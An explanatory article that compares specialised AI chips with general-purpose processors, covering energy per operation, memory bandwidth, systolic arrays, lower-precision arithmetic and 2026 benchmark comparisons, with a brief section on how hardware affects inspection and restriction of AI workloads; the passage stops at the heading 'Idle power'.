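# Specialised AI Chips and General-Purpose Processors: Efficiency, Flexibility and Safety Oversight

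## What separates a general-purpose processor from a specialised AI chip?

A general-purpose processor runs any program by executing a sequence of simple instructions. The standard example is the central processing unit (CPU) in a laptop or server. Designers arrange the circuits of a specialised AI chip for neural network calculations, so it runs other programs poorly or not at all. Many designs lie between these two, and the most specialised chips can run only one AI model.

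Companies build more specialised chips because they usually do the same calculation with less energy or less delay. Specialisation also matters for AI safety, because auditors and governments that want to know or limit what an AI system computes depend on what its chips report and what they can run.

### The arithmetic of a neural network

To a chip, a neural network is a very large set of numbers, the weights, plus a procedure for combining them with an input. Most of that procedure is matrix multiplication. One layer of a network takes a list of n input numbers x and a table of weights W, and each of its outputs is a sum:

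yᵢ = Wᵢ₁x₁ + Wᵢ₂x₂ + … + Wᵢₙxₙ

A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs takes nearly 17 million of them for every token, the word or word fragment that a language model handles as one unit. The outputs of a layer don't depend on one another, so a chip can compute thousands at once. In an ordinary layer, the list of multiplications is also the same whatever the input values are. *AI Chips*, a 2020 report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the calculations as "identical, predictable, independent". Most other software has little of this regularity because it contains many decisions that depend on earlier results.

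Chips do this arithmetic for two purposes, training and inference. Training sets the weights. A computer runs examples through the network, measures the error and adjusts the weights to reduce it, and for a large model it repeats this for weeks. It has to store intermediate results because the size of each adjustment depends on them. Inference uses the finished weights, which no longer change, to produce outputs. Somebody is often waiting for the answer, and *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) treats that wait and memory as the two main problems for inference hardware.

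Language model inference has two phases. Prefill processes the whole prompt at once and produces the first token of the answer. Prompts can run to tens of thousands of tokens, according to *Maia 200* (2026), a paper on Microsoft's inference chip. Decode then produces the rest of the answer one token at a time, since each new token depends on all the earlier ones. Both phases use a store of intermediate results called the key-value cache, which prefill fills and every decode step reads and adds to. Ma and Patterson observe that prefill is much like training. Decode is different work, and operators often run the two phases on different servers.

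The difference comes down to how much use a chip gets out of each number it fetches. Engineers call this arithmetic intensity: the number of operations done per byte moved from memory. Take weights of two bytes each. During decode for a single user, the chip fetches a weight, does one multiplication and one addition with it, and has no further use for it until the next token, so the intensity is about 1. During prefill of a 1,000-token prompt the same weight, once fetched, can serve all 1,000 tokens, and the intensity is nearer 1,000. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, use a standard formula for the consequence:

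attainable rate = min(P, B × I)

Here P is the chip's peak rate of arithmetic, B is the rate at which memory delivers bytes, and I is the arithmetic intensity. When I is smaller than P/B, the arithmetic units are idle part of the time because data arrives too slowly. Serving many users together reduces the weight data fetched per user, because one fetch serves the whole batch. But each user has a separate key-value cache, so attention (the step in which the model uses information from earlier tokens) stays limited by memory bandwidth during decode, however large the batch.

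Much of AI chip design concerns where to store data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory dies beside the processor. SRAM is on the processor itself, which makes it much quicker to reach, but it is much smaller because it competes with the arithmetic units for room on the chip. Patel and Singh list 80 GB of HBM for NVIDIA's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, and about 230 MB of SRAM for the first chip from Groq, whose design relied on SRAM alone. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model take up 140 GB at two bytes each, and a context of 128,000 tokens would add about 43 GB of cache.

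Groq and Cerebras both set out to do without external memory. That was plausible when they started a decade ago, Ma and Patterson write, but language models soon outgrew the SRAM and both companies had to add external memory. Other chips are designed with both kinds of memory from the start. Google's TPU 8i, for example, has 288 GB of HBM and 384 MB of SRAM (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026, *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*).

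### From the CPU to the hardwired model chip

Google's *Ask a Techspert*, an explainer for lay readers, calls CPUs, GPUs and TPUs "progressively more specialized". *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends*, by Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues (2025) at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, uses a finer scale that sorts AI hardware into seven categories. In this scheme, a kernel is a small program for one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, and scheduling is the choice of what happens when. Scheduling is dynamic if it is done by the chip during the run, and static if it is done beforehand by a compiler, the software that translates a program into the chip's own instructions.

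| Category in the Lincoln survey | Examples | Flexibility | Scheduling | Time to redesign code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU core | Ordinary CPUs | Very high | Dynamic, by instruction | Seconds |
| CPU vector engine | Units inside CPUs that process several numbers at once | Medium low | Dynamic, by instruction | Seconds |
| Parallel thread accelerator | GPUs | Medium | Dynamic, by kernel | Seconds to minutes |
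| Tensor array accelerator | Google's TPU, Groq, the tensor cores inside NVIDIA GPUs | Medium low | Static, by kernel | Minutes |
| Microcore mesh accelerator | Cerebras, Tenstorrent | Medium | Static, by kernel | Minutes to hours |
| Computational block accelerator | FPGAs | Low | Fixed | Hours |
| Custom dataflow accelerator | Fully fixed chips | Very low | Fixed | Months |

A CPU can run whatever program its user chooses. It fetches an instruction, carries it out and moves to the next, and the result of one instruction can determine which comes next. Google Cloud's *TPU architecture* notes that the same chip can run a word processor, control a rocket engine or classify images with a neural network.

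A GPU (graphics processing unit) has thousands of arithmetic units that work in parallel. The user still writes the program and can replace it within seconds or minutes. As the program runs, the chip's scheduler decides which group of units does each piece of work. The main limitation for the user is that a GPU handles code poorly when it does not split into many similar pieces.

Google's TPU (tensor processing unit, a tensor being an array of numbers) is built mainly for one kind of arithmetic, multiplying numbers and adding up the results. Its core is a grid of multiply-accumulate units, 256 by 256 in recent versions. Wires connect neighbouring units directly, so a partial sum passes from one to the next without being stored in memory. The path that numbers take through the grid is fixed, but users can change the model and the program, provided that Google's XLA compiler can translate the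 calculation for the TPU. Google Cloud's *Introduction to Cloud TPU* explains that the rest of the program runs on the host machine.

Google has recently begun to specialise its chips by type of job as well. In January 2026, Ma and Patterson wrote that no GPU or TPU existed solely for language-model inference. In April, Gupta and Mugazambi presented two separate chips, TPU 8t for large-scale training and TPU 8i for serving users. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* now lists four systems in the same generation. The 8t and 8i differ in emphasis, but both "support the full AI lifecycle", so the 8i is not limited to inference.

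SambaNova's chips give the user some control over the layout. *The xPU-athalon* (Golden, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of eight AI hardware platforms, describes a mesh of small memory units and compute units that can act either as a TPU-like grid or as a set of arithmetic units all doing the same operation, depending on the workload. Engineers call this a reconfigurable dataflow design. The user can change the model, and the compiler then lays out a new route for the data across the chip. The Lincoln categories don't include this design, which falls somewhere between the tensor processors and the FPGA.

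Cerebras makes a single chip from a whole silicon wafer, with 900,000 small cores and the SRAM spread among them. The user can change the model and the program, and can even program individual cores. Golden and colleagues, for example, wrote code in Cerebras's low-level language that made one core send data to another at a chosen distance. However, the program and weights must be loaded before a run, and changing either means reloading the chip. Reuther and colleagues rate this class of chip as more flexible than the TPU's class and as flexible as GPUs, so flexibility does not fall at every step down the table.

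Groq's chips fix the order of operations before a program runs. NVIDIA licensed the technology in December 2025 and now has its own version, the Groq 3 LPU (language processing unit). NVIDIA says a compiler explicitly schedules computation, data movement and synchronisation, replacing a hardware scheduler that would work at run time. ServeTheHome, a hardware news site that covered the chip at the Hot Chips conference in 2026, reports that it has no branching. Users can still compile a different model for the chip, but once the program starts, the data cannot change the order of operations. This repeatability is of interest to anyone who wants to check a computation afterwards.

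The FPGA (field-programmable gate array) is harder to place. Patel and Singh put it midway between GPUs and fixed chips because its user can rewire the circuits after manufacture, while Reuther and colleagues rank it second-least flexible. Both placements make sense, depending on the timescale. Over the years, users can rewire an FPGA as model designs change, which they cannot do with a fixed chip. During any one run, however, it is as rigid as a fixed chip, and a new design takes hours to prepare. According to the survey, FPGAs are used in practice in embedded devices for which the builder has already chosen the model.

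The most specialised chips are fully fixed. Engineers call them ASICs (application-specific integrated circuits), but Google Cloud also applies that term to the TPU, which can run many different models. Reuther and colleagues put the TPU in another category and reserve "ASIC" for chips whose computation is fixed at manufacture. They write that they see few of these because most AI applications need to support several models on the same hardware. The extreme case is a hardwired model chip, which has the weights of one model built into its circuits. The HC1, from the start-up Taalas, can run only Llama 3.1 8B, according to heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*. Bajic notes in the company's announcement, *The path to ubiquitous AI*, that users can still set the size of the context window and add low-rank adapters (small sets of extra weights that adjust a model's behaviour).

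Which chips on this range count as "general-purpose" depends on who is comparing them and with what. Google Cloud, which rents out TPUs, writes that a GPU is "still a general-purpose processor". NVIDIA also calls its Rubin GPUs general-purpose, on a page that presents the Groq chip as the specialised partner. CSET counts GPUs as AI chips and only CPUs as general-purpose. Reuther and colleagues call NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs "true transformer/generative AI accelerators" because of their larger matrix engines and support for very short number formats.

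These descriptions are compatible. A modern data-centre GPU is a programmable parallel processor with dedicated matrix hardware inside it, and the Lincoln survey lists the two parts in different columns. CPUs have also gained specialised hardware. Many have had vector engines for decades, and Intel's Xeon server processors have had a matrix unit, called Advanced Matrix Extensions, since 2023. A Xeon with a matrix unit still runs every program that it ran without one. In the sense that matters for flexibility, a chip becomes specialised by losing general circuits rather than by gaining special ones, so what a user can still make it do is a better guide than its label.

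### Inspection and restriction

Oversight here means the ability of an operator, an auditor or a government to inspect or restrict what an AI workload computes. A workload is a job run on the hardware, such as a training run or a chatbot service. Inspection means finding out which model is running, whether the job is training or inference, and whether a result came from the computation its owner claims. Restriction can include preventing a chip from running certain kinds of job, or preventing certain people or organisations from obtaining the chip.

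A chip can make its use easy to inspect but do little to limit what its owner runs, or the reverse. An auditor with full access to a CPU server can examine a program down to single instructions, but that access doesn't stop the owner from loading a different program the next day. A hardwired model chip can run only the model built into its circuits, yet an outsider may learn nothing from it about the prompts it answers.

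How much of a system can be inspected also depends on who is inspecting it. Golden and colleagues needed help from cluster administrators, who held the necessary privileges, to measure the power draw of Cerebras and SambaNova systems. A data-centre operator already has such privileges, but an outside auditor needs the operator to grant them, voluntarily or under compulsion.

Efforts to restrict AI have mostly begun with hardware sales. CSET argued in 2020 that general-purpose AI software, datasets and algorithms are not effective targets for controls, which puts the focus on chips. Sales controls determine who may own a chip but not what the owner runs on it, and this gap is larger for chips that can run more kinds of programs.

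## Why does a specialised chip use less energy for the same calculation?

A general-purpose processor uses very little of its energy for arithmetic. Most of the rest goes into handling instructions and moving data, and a specialised chip saves energy mainly by doing less of both. It can also use numbers with fewer bits, which reduces the energy needed for the arithmetic itself. For language models, the size of the saving depends heavily on how many people are using the chip at once.

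### The price of an operation

The standard figures come from Horowitz's *Computing's Energy Problem (and what we can do about it)* (2014). They are in picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule) and describe chips of roughly the 45-nanometre generation. The arithmetic rows below come from *Functions to compute energy per operation on a chip*, a programmer's script that copies his values, and the memory row is the range that Patel and Singh take from him. The instruction row comes from a simple processor that Hameed, Qadeer and colleagues analysed in *Understanding sources of inefficiency in general-purpose chips* (2010), so it is only roughly comparable with the other rows.

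| Operation | Energy (pJ) |
|---|---|
| Add two 8-bit integers | 0.03 |
| Add two 32-bit integers | 0.1 |
| Multiply two 8-bit integers | 0.2 |
| Multiply two 16-bit floating-point numbers | 1.1 |
| Multiply two 32-bit floating-point numbers | 3.7 |
| Carry out one instruction on a simple processor | about 140 |
| Read 64 bits from memory outside the chip | 1,300 to 2,600 |

The last row matters most for AI. A 16-bit weight is a quarter of a 64-bit read, so fetching it takes 325 to 650 pJ, which is 300 to 600 times the energy of the multiplication that uses it. Transistors have improved since then, and *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) gives much lower figures of about 0.15 pJ for a 16-bit floating-point operation and about 5 pJ per bit for access to external memory. On those figures, fetching the weight takes about 80 pJ, still more than 500 times the energy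 of the operation.

### Instruction overhead

To add two numbers, a CPU fetches an instruction, decodes it, reads the numbers from its registers (small stores next to the arithmetic units), adds them and writes the result back. Fast CPUs also predict which way the program will branch, start on later instructions early, and discard the results if the prediction was wrong.

*Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators* (Dally, Turakhia and Han, 2020) estimates that fetching and interpreting an instruction takes 10 to 4,000 times as much energy as a simple operation such as an addition. The top of the range comes from the ARM A-15 processor core, which uses over 250 pJ to carry out an add instruction, while the 32-bit addition alone needs only 0.063 pJ. The paper estimates that this overhead uses more than 90% of the energy in a simple processor that takes instructions strictly in order, and more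 than 99.9% in one that reorders them.

These multiples are so large partly because an integer addition uses less energy than almost any other processor operation. In Horowitz's figures, a 32-bit floating-point multiplication uses 37 times as much energy, so the same overhead is a much smaller multiple of that.

An instruction on a specialised chip can start far more work than one on a general-purpose processor. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes Google's first TPU, which has about a dozen instructions. The one for matrix multiplication is 12 bytes long and, with a batch of 200 inputs, starts 13 million multiply-accumulates, so the energy spent handling the instruction is close to zero per operation. The chip also has no caches, branch prediction or instruction reordering, and its control circuits take up just 2%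 of its area.

### Data reuse in a systolic array

Cheap instructions would save little if the chip still went back to memory for every number. The first TPU avoids this with its 256 by 256 grid of multiply-accumulate units, which engineers call a systolic array. The grid multiplies a list of 256 inputs by a table of 256 × 256 weights, as follows:

1. The chip loads one weight into each unit, and the weights stay there.
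2. The inputs enter from the left, the first into row 1, the second into row 2 one clock cycle later, and so on down the grid.
3. Each unit multiplies the input by its weight and adds the product to the partial sum that has just arrived from the unit above. It then passes the new sum down and the input to the right.
4. A sum that has passed through all 256 units in its column leaves at the bottom.

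The grid reads each input from the on-chip buffer once and uses it in 256 units. It adds 256 products into each sum before the chip has to store the result. It also reuses each weight for every list of inputs in the batch, so in a batch of 200 it uses each weight 200 times. For one list in that batch, the grid does 65,536 multiply-accumulates with about 584 reads, of which 256 are for input data and about 328 are the list's share of loading the weights. A chip that fetched both numbers for every multiplication would need 131,072 reads. Jouppi and colleagues say the design is meant to reduce these reads, because reading a large SRAM takes much more power than the arithmetic does.

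The grid needs a steady supply of work. According to *Analyzing and Mitigating the Impact of Permanent Faults on a Systolic Array* (2018), an N by N array takes 2N + B clock cycles to process a batch of B lists, because the first values must travel across the grid before results come out. With N = 256, a single list takes 513 cycles and 200 lists take only 712. The TPU hides some of this delay by overlapping one operation with the next.

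A larger grid would use each value more often, but only with matrices that fill it. Jouppi and colleagues modelled a 512 by 512 grid and found that average performance fell slightly. For example, one of Google's applications used a 600 by 600 matrix. The 256 by 256 grid covers it in nine steps, which take 18 microseconds in total. The larger grid needs only four steps, but each takes four times as long, so the total is 32 microseconds. *How to keep pushing ML accelerator performance?* (Verhelst, Benini and Verma, 2025) reports that Google reduced the grid to 128 by 128 in later TPUs to waste fewer units, although its recent chips are back at 256 by 256.

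### Lower-precision numbers

A multiplier combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so the energy it uses grows roughly with the square of the numbers' length in bits. Horowitz's values fit this well, with 3.1 pJ for a 32-bit integer multiplication and 0.2 pJ, about a sixteenth as much, for an 8-bit one. When Google designed the first TPU, training mostly used floating-point numbers, but 8-bit integers were usually good enough for inference. Jouppi and colleagues cite figures in which an 8-bit integer multiplication takes a sixth of the energy and chip area of a 16-bit floating-point one. For addition, the figures are 1/13 of the energy and 1/38 of the area.

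Shorter numbers also mean fewer bits to fetch, which can save more energy than the simpler arithmetic does. Verhelst and colleagues describe Neureka, a research accelerator that accepts weights of 2 to 8 bits. Cutting the weights from 8 bits to 2 raised its efficiency from 2.68 to 8.84 trillion operations per second per watt. The gain is less than fourfold because some of the chip's work does not depend on the length of the weights.

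Storing numbers in fewer bits reduces a model's accuracy. Verhelst and colleagues report that production models can go down to 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations (the intermediate values passed between layers), but that one-bit numbers cause a significant loss of accuracy.

Programmable chips can use low-precision numbers too, and GPUs do. On an ordinary CPU, however, they would save almost no energy when arithmetic is done one operation at a time. Replacing a 1.1 pJ multiplication with a 0.2 pJ one makes little difference if the instruction around it uses 140 pJ. Lower precision saves a larger share of the energy once a designer has removed most of that overhead.

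### Memory on the chip

The energy needed to move a bit is proportional to the distance it travels. Dally and colleagues estimate that 14-nanometre chips use 0.1 pJ per bit per millimetre of on-chip wire. In their model, reading a bit takes 0.05 pJ from a small 8-kilobyte memory, about 0.7 pJ from 100 megabytes of on-chip memory, mostly because the bit travels further, and about 4 pJ from an efficient external memory. Reading from the large on-chip memory therefore takes about a sixth as much energy as reading from external memory, and reading from a small memory beside the arithmetic units takes far less.

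Because a neural network's calculations are predictable, a compiler can set in advance which numbers the on-chip memory will hold and when. The first TPU has 28 megabytes of memory that works this way. A CPU's cache instead selects what to keep based on recent use, which requires extra circuits.

Once a designer has removed the other overheads, memory accounts for most of the energy a chip still uses. Darwin, a genetics accelerator designed by Dally and colleagues, compares DNA sequences. One step of the comparison takes 81,000 picojoules (pJ) on an Intel server processor and 3.1 pJ on Darwin. Of the 3.1 pJ, the arithmetic uses only 0.3 pJ, and storing a single 4-bit result uses the rest.

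### The roofline model

Engineers call the formula for a chip's attainable rate, min(P, B × I), the roofline model because its graph slopes upward and then runs flat. The graph flattens at an arithmetic intensity of P/B.

On the first TPU, this corner marks how many times the grid must reuse each set of weights to stay busy while the next set loads. A full set is 65,536 bytes. External memory delivers 34 gigabytes a second, or about 49 bytes per clock cycle, so the next set takes about 1,350 cycles to arrive. The grid can take in one list of inputs per cycle, so it must use each set of weights on at least 1,350 lists to stay busy.

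Few of Google's applications came close. One network in the busiest group used each weight 200 times per fetch. The roofline model gives it a ceiling of 13.6 trillion operations a second, and Jouppi and colleagues measured 12.3 trillion on a chip with a peak of 92 trillion. An image network with far more reuse reached 86 trillion. A second image network also had enough reuse on average to reach the peak, but it reached only 14.1 trillion because some of its layers filled only part of the grid and others had to wait for weights.

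The same reasoning gives the speed of a language model for one user. Take Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, at 16 bits each. The weights come to 16 GB, and during decode the chip has to read all of them for every token. Golden and colleagues list a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes a second for the H100, so

time per token = 16 GB ÷ 3.35 TB/s ≈ 4.8 milliseconds

or about 209 tokens a second. No improvement in the arithmetic units would raise that number. They are nearly idle: each token needs about 16 billion operations, so the chip does 3.35 trillion a second out of a peak of about 990 trillion. (Golden and colleagues list double that peak, a figure that assumes the chip can skip half of the weights because they are zero.) Storing the weights in 8 bits would double the ceiling to about 419 tokens a second, since the chip would have half as much to read.

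For energy, Verhelst and colleagues use a related formula. Time spent on memory and time spent on arithmetic can overlap, but their energy costs always add up:

energy per operation = E(arithmetic) + E(memory, per byte) ÷ I

The 2023 estimates are 0.15 pJ per operation and 40 pJ per byte, so decoding for a single user at an intensity of 1 operation per byte takes about 40.15 pJ per operation. Arithmetic units that used no energy would reduce this by only 0.4%. A specialised chip can therefore save much energy on this job only by changing where the weights are stored, how many bits each one takes, or how often the chip reads them.

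### Serving many users at once

Reading the weights less often per token is the easiest of these, because serving users in batches needs no special hardware. Each user's key-value cache still adds to the data that must be read, and for this model Patel and Singh put it at 0.54 GB for a context of about 4,000 tokens. The table uses the bandwidth of an H100 and the energy estimate of 5 pJ per bit. Its speeds are upper limits that leave out other delays, and its energy figures are rough estimates.

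| Users in the batch | Data read per step | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, total | Memory energy per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.5 GB | 203 | 203 | 0.66 J |
| 8 | 20.3 GB | 165 | 1,320 | 0.10 J |
| 32 | 33.2 GB | 101 | 3,230 | 0.04 J |
| 100 | 69.7 GB | 48 | 4,810 | 0.03 J |

Each user waits longer, but the energy used for memory falls by a factor of more than 20, which leaves less energy for on-chip memory to save. The fall slows because the caches come to account for most of the data read. At very long contexts, this happens even with one user. At 128,000 tokens, the cache for this model is 17.2 GB, which is larger than the weights.

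The speed advantage of on-chip memory narrows for a similar reason. Golden and colleagues list 80 terabytes a second for the SRAM of the first Groq chip, 24 times the bandwidth of an H100, and a peak of 188 trillion operations a second. If we ignore the caches and assume two-byte weights, the arithmetic intensity equals the number of users who share each read. The Groq chip reaches its arithmetic limit with three users, and larger batches don't increase its rate. The H100 keeps gaining until almost 300 users. It matches the Groq chip at about 56 users, and with a full batch it does over five times as many operations per second.

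Capacity is the other constraint. The Groq chip holds 0.23 GB, so 16 GB of weights need

16 ÷ 0.23 ≈ 70 chips

before there is room for any cache. One user with 4,000 tokens of context would need the space of more than two further chips. One H100 holds all the weights and the caches of 100 such users. A person who wants the fastest possible answer may still prefer the 70 chips. If each read its own share of the weights in turn, the ceiling for one user would be about 5,000 tokens a second instead of 209. But data must pass between the chips for every token, and when Golden and colleagues modelled a larger Llama model, that traffic cost Groq its place among the best options for decode.

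### Special instructions in a programmable chip

A designer can get rid of instruction overhead by adding a special instruction, and the circuits that carry it out, to a programmable chip instead of building a whole new one. For example, NVIDIA's V100 GPU has an instruction that multiplies two 4 by 4 matrices of 16-bit numbers and adds the result to a third, which takes 128 operations. A later version for 8-bit integers does 1,024.

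Dally and colleagues estimate that arithmetic uses 77% of the energy of the GPU's 16-bit instruction and 87% of the energy of its 8-bit one. A dedicated engine such as a TPU could therefore save at most the remaining 23% or 13% on the multiplication. The rest of the GPU can still run the other layers of a network, including new kinds of layer invented later.

This estimate is based on figures for individual operations and covers only the core multiplication. Dally was NVIDIA's chief scientist when he co-wrote the article. According to the article, a dedicated chip may be better at moving data, and a GPU is larger and more expensive because it carries circuits that matrix multiplication doesn't use. Even so, it is hard to dispute that little instruction overhead is left to remove when one instruction starts a thousand operations.

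By contrast, GPUs had no special instruction for genetics. Dally and colleagues wrote a DNA comparison program for a GPU in one day and got about 25 times the efficiency of a CPU. Two months of work on an FPGA gave four times the efficiency of the GPU, and a fixed chip was 16 times as efficient as the FPGA, or about 64 times as efficient as the GPU. They argue that adding one instruction for the central step of the comparison would close the gap between the GPU and the fixed chip.

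### From a processor to a video encoder

Hameed and colleagues specialised a general-purpose design step by step for compressing high-definition video in the H.264 format, and measured in simulation how much energy each change saved. The original design had four simple processor cores and used about 500 times as much energy per frame as a chip built only for this job.

Instructions account for only part of the 500-fold difference in energy use. Removing all the energy used to fetch them would have improved efficiency by less than a third. Removing the energy used by everything except the arithmetic units would have saved a factor of 20, still far short of 500, because the arithmetic units themselves were poorly suited to the task.

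The first round of changes added features that CPUs and GPUs already have. One instruction could now process 8 to 18 numbers, the core could start two or three instructions at once, and some common sequences became single instructions. These changes cut energy use by a factor of about 10, but the processor still used about 50 times as much energy as the fixed chip, and around 90% of it still went on overhead. Video compression mostly uses integers of 8 to 16 bits, and adding or subtracting them takes so little energy that even a dozen operations at a time use less than the overhead of the instruction that runs them.

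The second round was much more specific. To find how a block of the picture has moved between frames, an encoder compares it with many nearby positions. Hameed and colleagues built an array that compares 256 pixels in one cycle, fed by storage that can shift a whole image block in any of four directions. They gave other parts of the encoder similar units. The encoder now used about 1/160 of the energy it had used at the start, within a factor of three of the fixed chip's energy use.

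The finished design was still a programmable processor with a compiler and debugging tools, but most of the saving came from circuits that are of little use outside video. Each part of the encoder needed two or three of these circuits, and designing each one required a detailed understanding of the algorithm.

Neural networks are an easier case in one respect, because a single operation, matrix multiplication, makes up most of the work, so one specialised unit can serve many models. But Hameed and colleagues warn that if memory accounts for most of the energy, a specialised chip and a processor will not differ much in energy use, and engineers have to restructure the algorithm or the memory system instead. This warning applies to language models during decode for a single user, when memory accounts for most of the energy.

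### Where the gains run out

A chip can only speed up the part of a job that its special circuits handle. Amdahl's law gives the result. If a fraction f of the running time becomes s times faster and the rest stays as it was, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

With f = 0.9, the job can become at most 10 times faster, however large s is. The same limit applies to energy. In the video encoder, the final stage, which packs the data into a stream, used only 1.7% of the energy at first and gained almost nothing from the first round of changes. If it had not been improved later, the total energy saving could not have exceeded a factor of 59. Once the other stages had improved, it used more energy than any of them, so Hameed and colleagues had to redesign it separately.

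The first TPU had a similar problem with its host server. Jouppi and colleagues calculated that faster memory would make the chip 3.9 times as fast on Google's mix of applications. Including the time spent exchanging data with the host reduced the speedup to 3.2 times.

Sometimes designers can escape the limit by changing the algorithm. Existing DNA software spent most of its time filtering, which depends on memory, to avoid slow detailed comparisons. Special hardware would have made that software only four or five times faster. Darwin's designers made it filter far less and do 560 times as many detailed comparisons, which its hardware does very quickly. The whole job became more than 200 times faster.

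Adi Fuchs and David Wentzlaff argue in "The Accelerator Wall" (2019) that much of the past gain of specialised chips came from better transistors rather than better design. If so, these chips should improve more slowly as transistors stop improving. There is similar evidence for ordinary processors. *21st Century Computer Architecture* (2012), a white paper by researchers in the field, cites a study that attributed the growth in computer performance about equally to transistors and design, and credited design with an 80-fold improvement since 1985.

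The argument does not undermine comparisons between a specialised chip and a general one at a given moment. Darwin's transistors were three generations older than those of the Intel processor it beat, and the first TPU also used an older generation than the CPU that Google compared it with, so better transistors cannot explain those results. But the argument does give reason to doubt that such a gain can happen again. A designer can remove instruction overhead only once, and Dally and colleagues estimate that a modern GPU has little of it left in matrix multiplication.

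The gains from lower precision will also run out. Verhelst and colleagues cite an NVIDIA estimate that shorter numbers have made GPUs 16 times faster. Weights in production models are already down to 4 bits, and designers can halve that only twice before reaching a single bit.

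## How large are the gains on real AI workloads?

Google's first TPU ran neural networks about 15 times as fast as a GPU of its day. Comparisons from 2026 show smaller gains. When few people use the system, the fastest specialised chips produce text two to four times as fast as an H100. In a large training test, Google's TPU was slightly slower than NVIDIA's GPU. Results also depend on how the tester sets up the comparison, which can change the first TPU's result by a factor of about eight.

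### Google's first TPU

Google began work on its Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) in 2013, after projecting that three minutes of voice search per user per day would force it to double its data centres. The chip was in service by 2015. Jouppi and colleagues compared it with two processors from the same data centres, an 18-core Intel Haswell CPU and NVIDIA's K80 GPU.

The tests covered six of Google's own applications, which represented 95% of the TPU's work. Two were multilayer perceptrons (MLPs, plain stacks of layers), two were LSTMs (networks that read a sequence step by step), and two were convolutional networks (CNNs, common in image recognition). The largest had 100 million weights. All six were inference jobs, usually with a user waiting for the result. The table gives speed per chip, relative to a CPU speed of 1.

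| Application | GPU | TPU | TPU relative to GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP0 | 2.5 | 41.0 | 16.7 |
| MLP1 | 0.3 | 18.5 | 60.0 |
| LSTM0 | 0.4 | 3.5 | 8.0 |
| LSTM1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| CNN0 | 1.6 | 40.3 | 25.4 |
| CNN1 | 2.7 | 71.0 | 26.3 |
| Average, weighted by use | 1.9 | 29.2 | 15.3 |

The TPU was 60 times as fast as the GPU on one application and no faster on another. Both LSTMs spent more than half their time on the TPU waiting for weights to load, because the TPU's memory delivered only 34 gigabytes a second, compared with 160 for the GPU.

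Jouppi and colleagues compared the energy efficiency of whole servers. The TPU server did 17 to 34 times as much work per watt as the CPU server and 14 to 16 times as much as the GPU server. The two ends of each range come from different ways of averaging the results for the six applications.

These ratios are now mainly of historical interest. Each K80 chip had 2,496 multiply-accumulate units for 32-bit numbers, while the TPU had 65,536 for 8-bit numbers. NVIDIA has since greatly increased the peak speed of its GPUs by building in matrix units. A K80 chip, as Google ran it, could do 2.8 trillion operations a second, and an H100 can do about 990 trillion with 16-bit numbers. Networks have also grown, and even a small language model with 8 billion weights is 80 times the size of the largest network in Google's test.

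### Eight platforms in 2026

Golden and colleagues provide the broadest recent comparison. They tested three GPUs (NVIDIA's A100 and H100 and AMD's MI300X) and five specialised platforms (Cerebras's CS-3, SambaNova's SN-40, Groq's first chip, Habana's first-generation Gaudi, and Google's TPU v5e).

They had direct access to most of this hardware, including one Cerebras wafer and a rack of 72 Groq chips, and they rented the Gaudi and TPU chips from cloud providers. They had only the previous generation of SambaNova's chip, the SN-30, so they used it to measure power. They tested Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B. Their Groq rack could run only Llama 2 7B, and they used Groq's online service for the two Llama 3.1 models.

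For Llama 3.1 8B with few simultaneous requests, three specialised platforms had much shorter times per token than the H100:

| Platform | Time per token, H100 = 100% | Speed, H100 = 1 | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras CS-3 | 22.89% | 4.4 | Direct |
| Groq | 30.03% | 3.3 | Online service |
| SambaNova SN-40 | 48.61% | 2.1 | Online service |

The Cerebras result is the most reliable of these because it comes from a machine the researchers controlled. The measured gain is also far smaller than the data sheets might suggest. The wafer's on-chip memory has about 6,300 times the bandwidth of an H100's external memory, and decode speed for one user depends mainly on bandwidth. Once memory is that fast, other delays must account for most of the time. The study can't identify these delays because Cerebras's tools don't report how long each operation takes.

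The Groq and SambaNova figures are comparisons between services rather than chips. Each provider decides how many chips work on a request, and the network and the provider's software add delays. The chips might look better without those delays, but the researchers had no way to separate the delays from the chips' own performance.

### Many users and many chips

These results are for a lightly used system. Golden and colleagues could not test every platform under heavier load because their Cerebras and Groq set-ups did not support larger batches, so they calculated each platform's speed and energy use from its specifications. Their main example was Llama 3.1 70B with a sequence of 128,000 tokens.

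They looked for platforms on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other platform is both faster and uses less energy per token. With small batches, Cerebras is best in both prefill and decode. As the batch grows, it drops off the frontier, sooner in prefill than in decode, and SambaNova, the MI300X, the H100 and the TPU take its place. This fits the earlier calculation that on-chip memory loses much of its advantage when many users share each read of the weights.

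The batch size at which the best choice of chip changes depends on sequence length and model size. With Llama 3.1 405B, for example, the H100 and MI300X are on the frontier alongside Cerebras even at a batch size of one.

Whether Groq is on the frontier for decode depends on how the calculation treats communication between chips. The 70B model needs between 2 and 576 chips, depending on the platform, and Groq's chips have the least memory by far. The chips can split each layer between them, in which case they must exchange partial results before the next layer can start, or they can hold successive layers and pass intermediate values from one chip to the next for every token. Groq would be on the frontier if all this communication could happen during calculation and add no delay, but it isn't when the calculation allows for a more realistic delay.

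A test of single operations would not reveal this problem. In such tests, Golden and colleagues found that Groq was 14 times as fast as an H100 at matrix multiplication and 300 times as fast at calculating reciprocal square roots, but only 1.6 times as fast at calculating sines. None of these numbers predicts how fast a language model will run on hundreds of connected chips.

### Idle power

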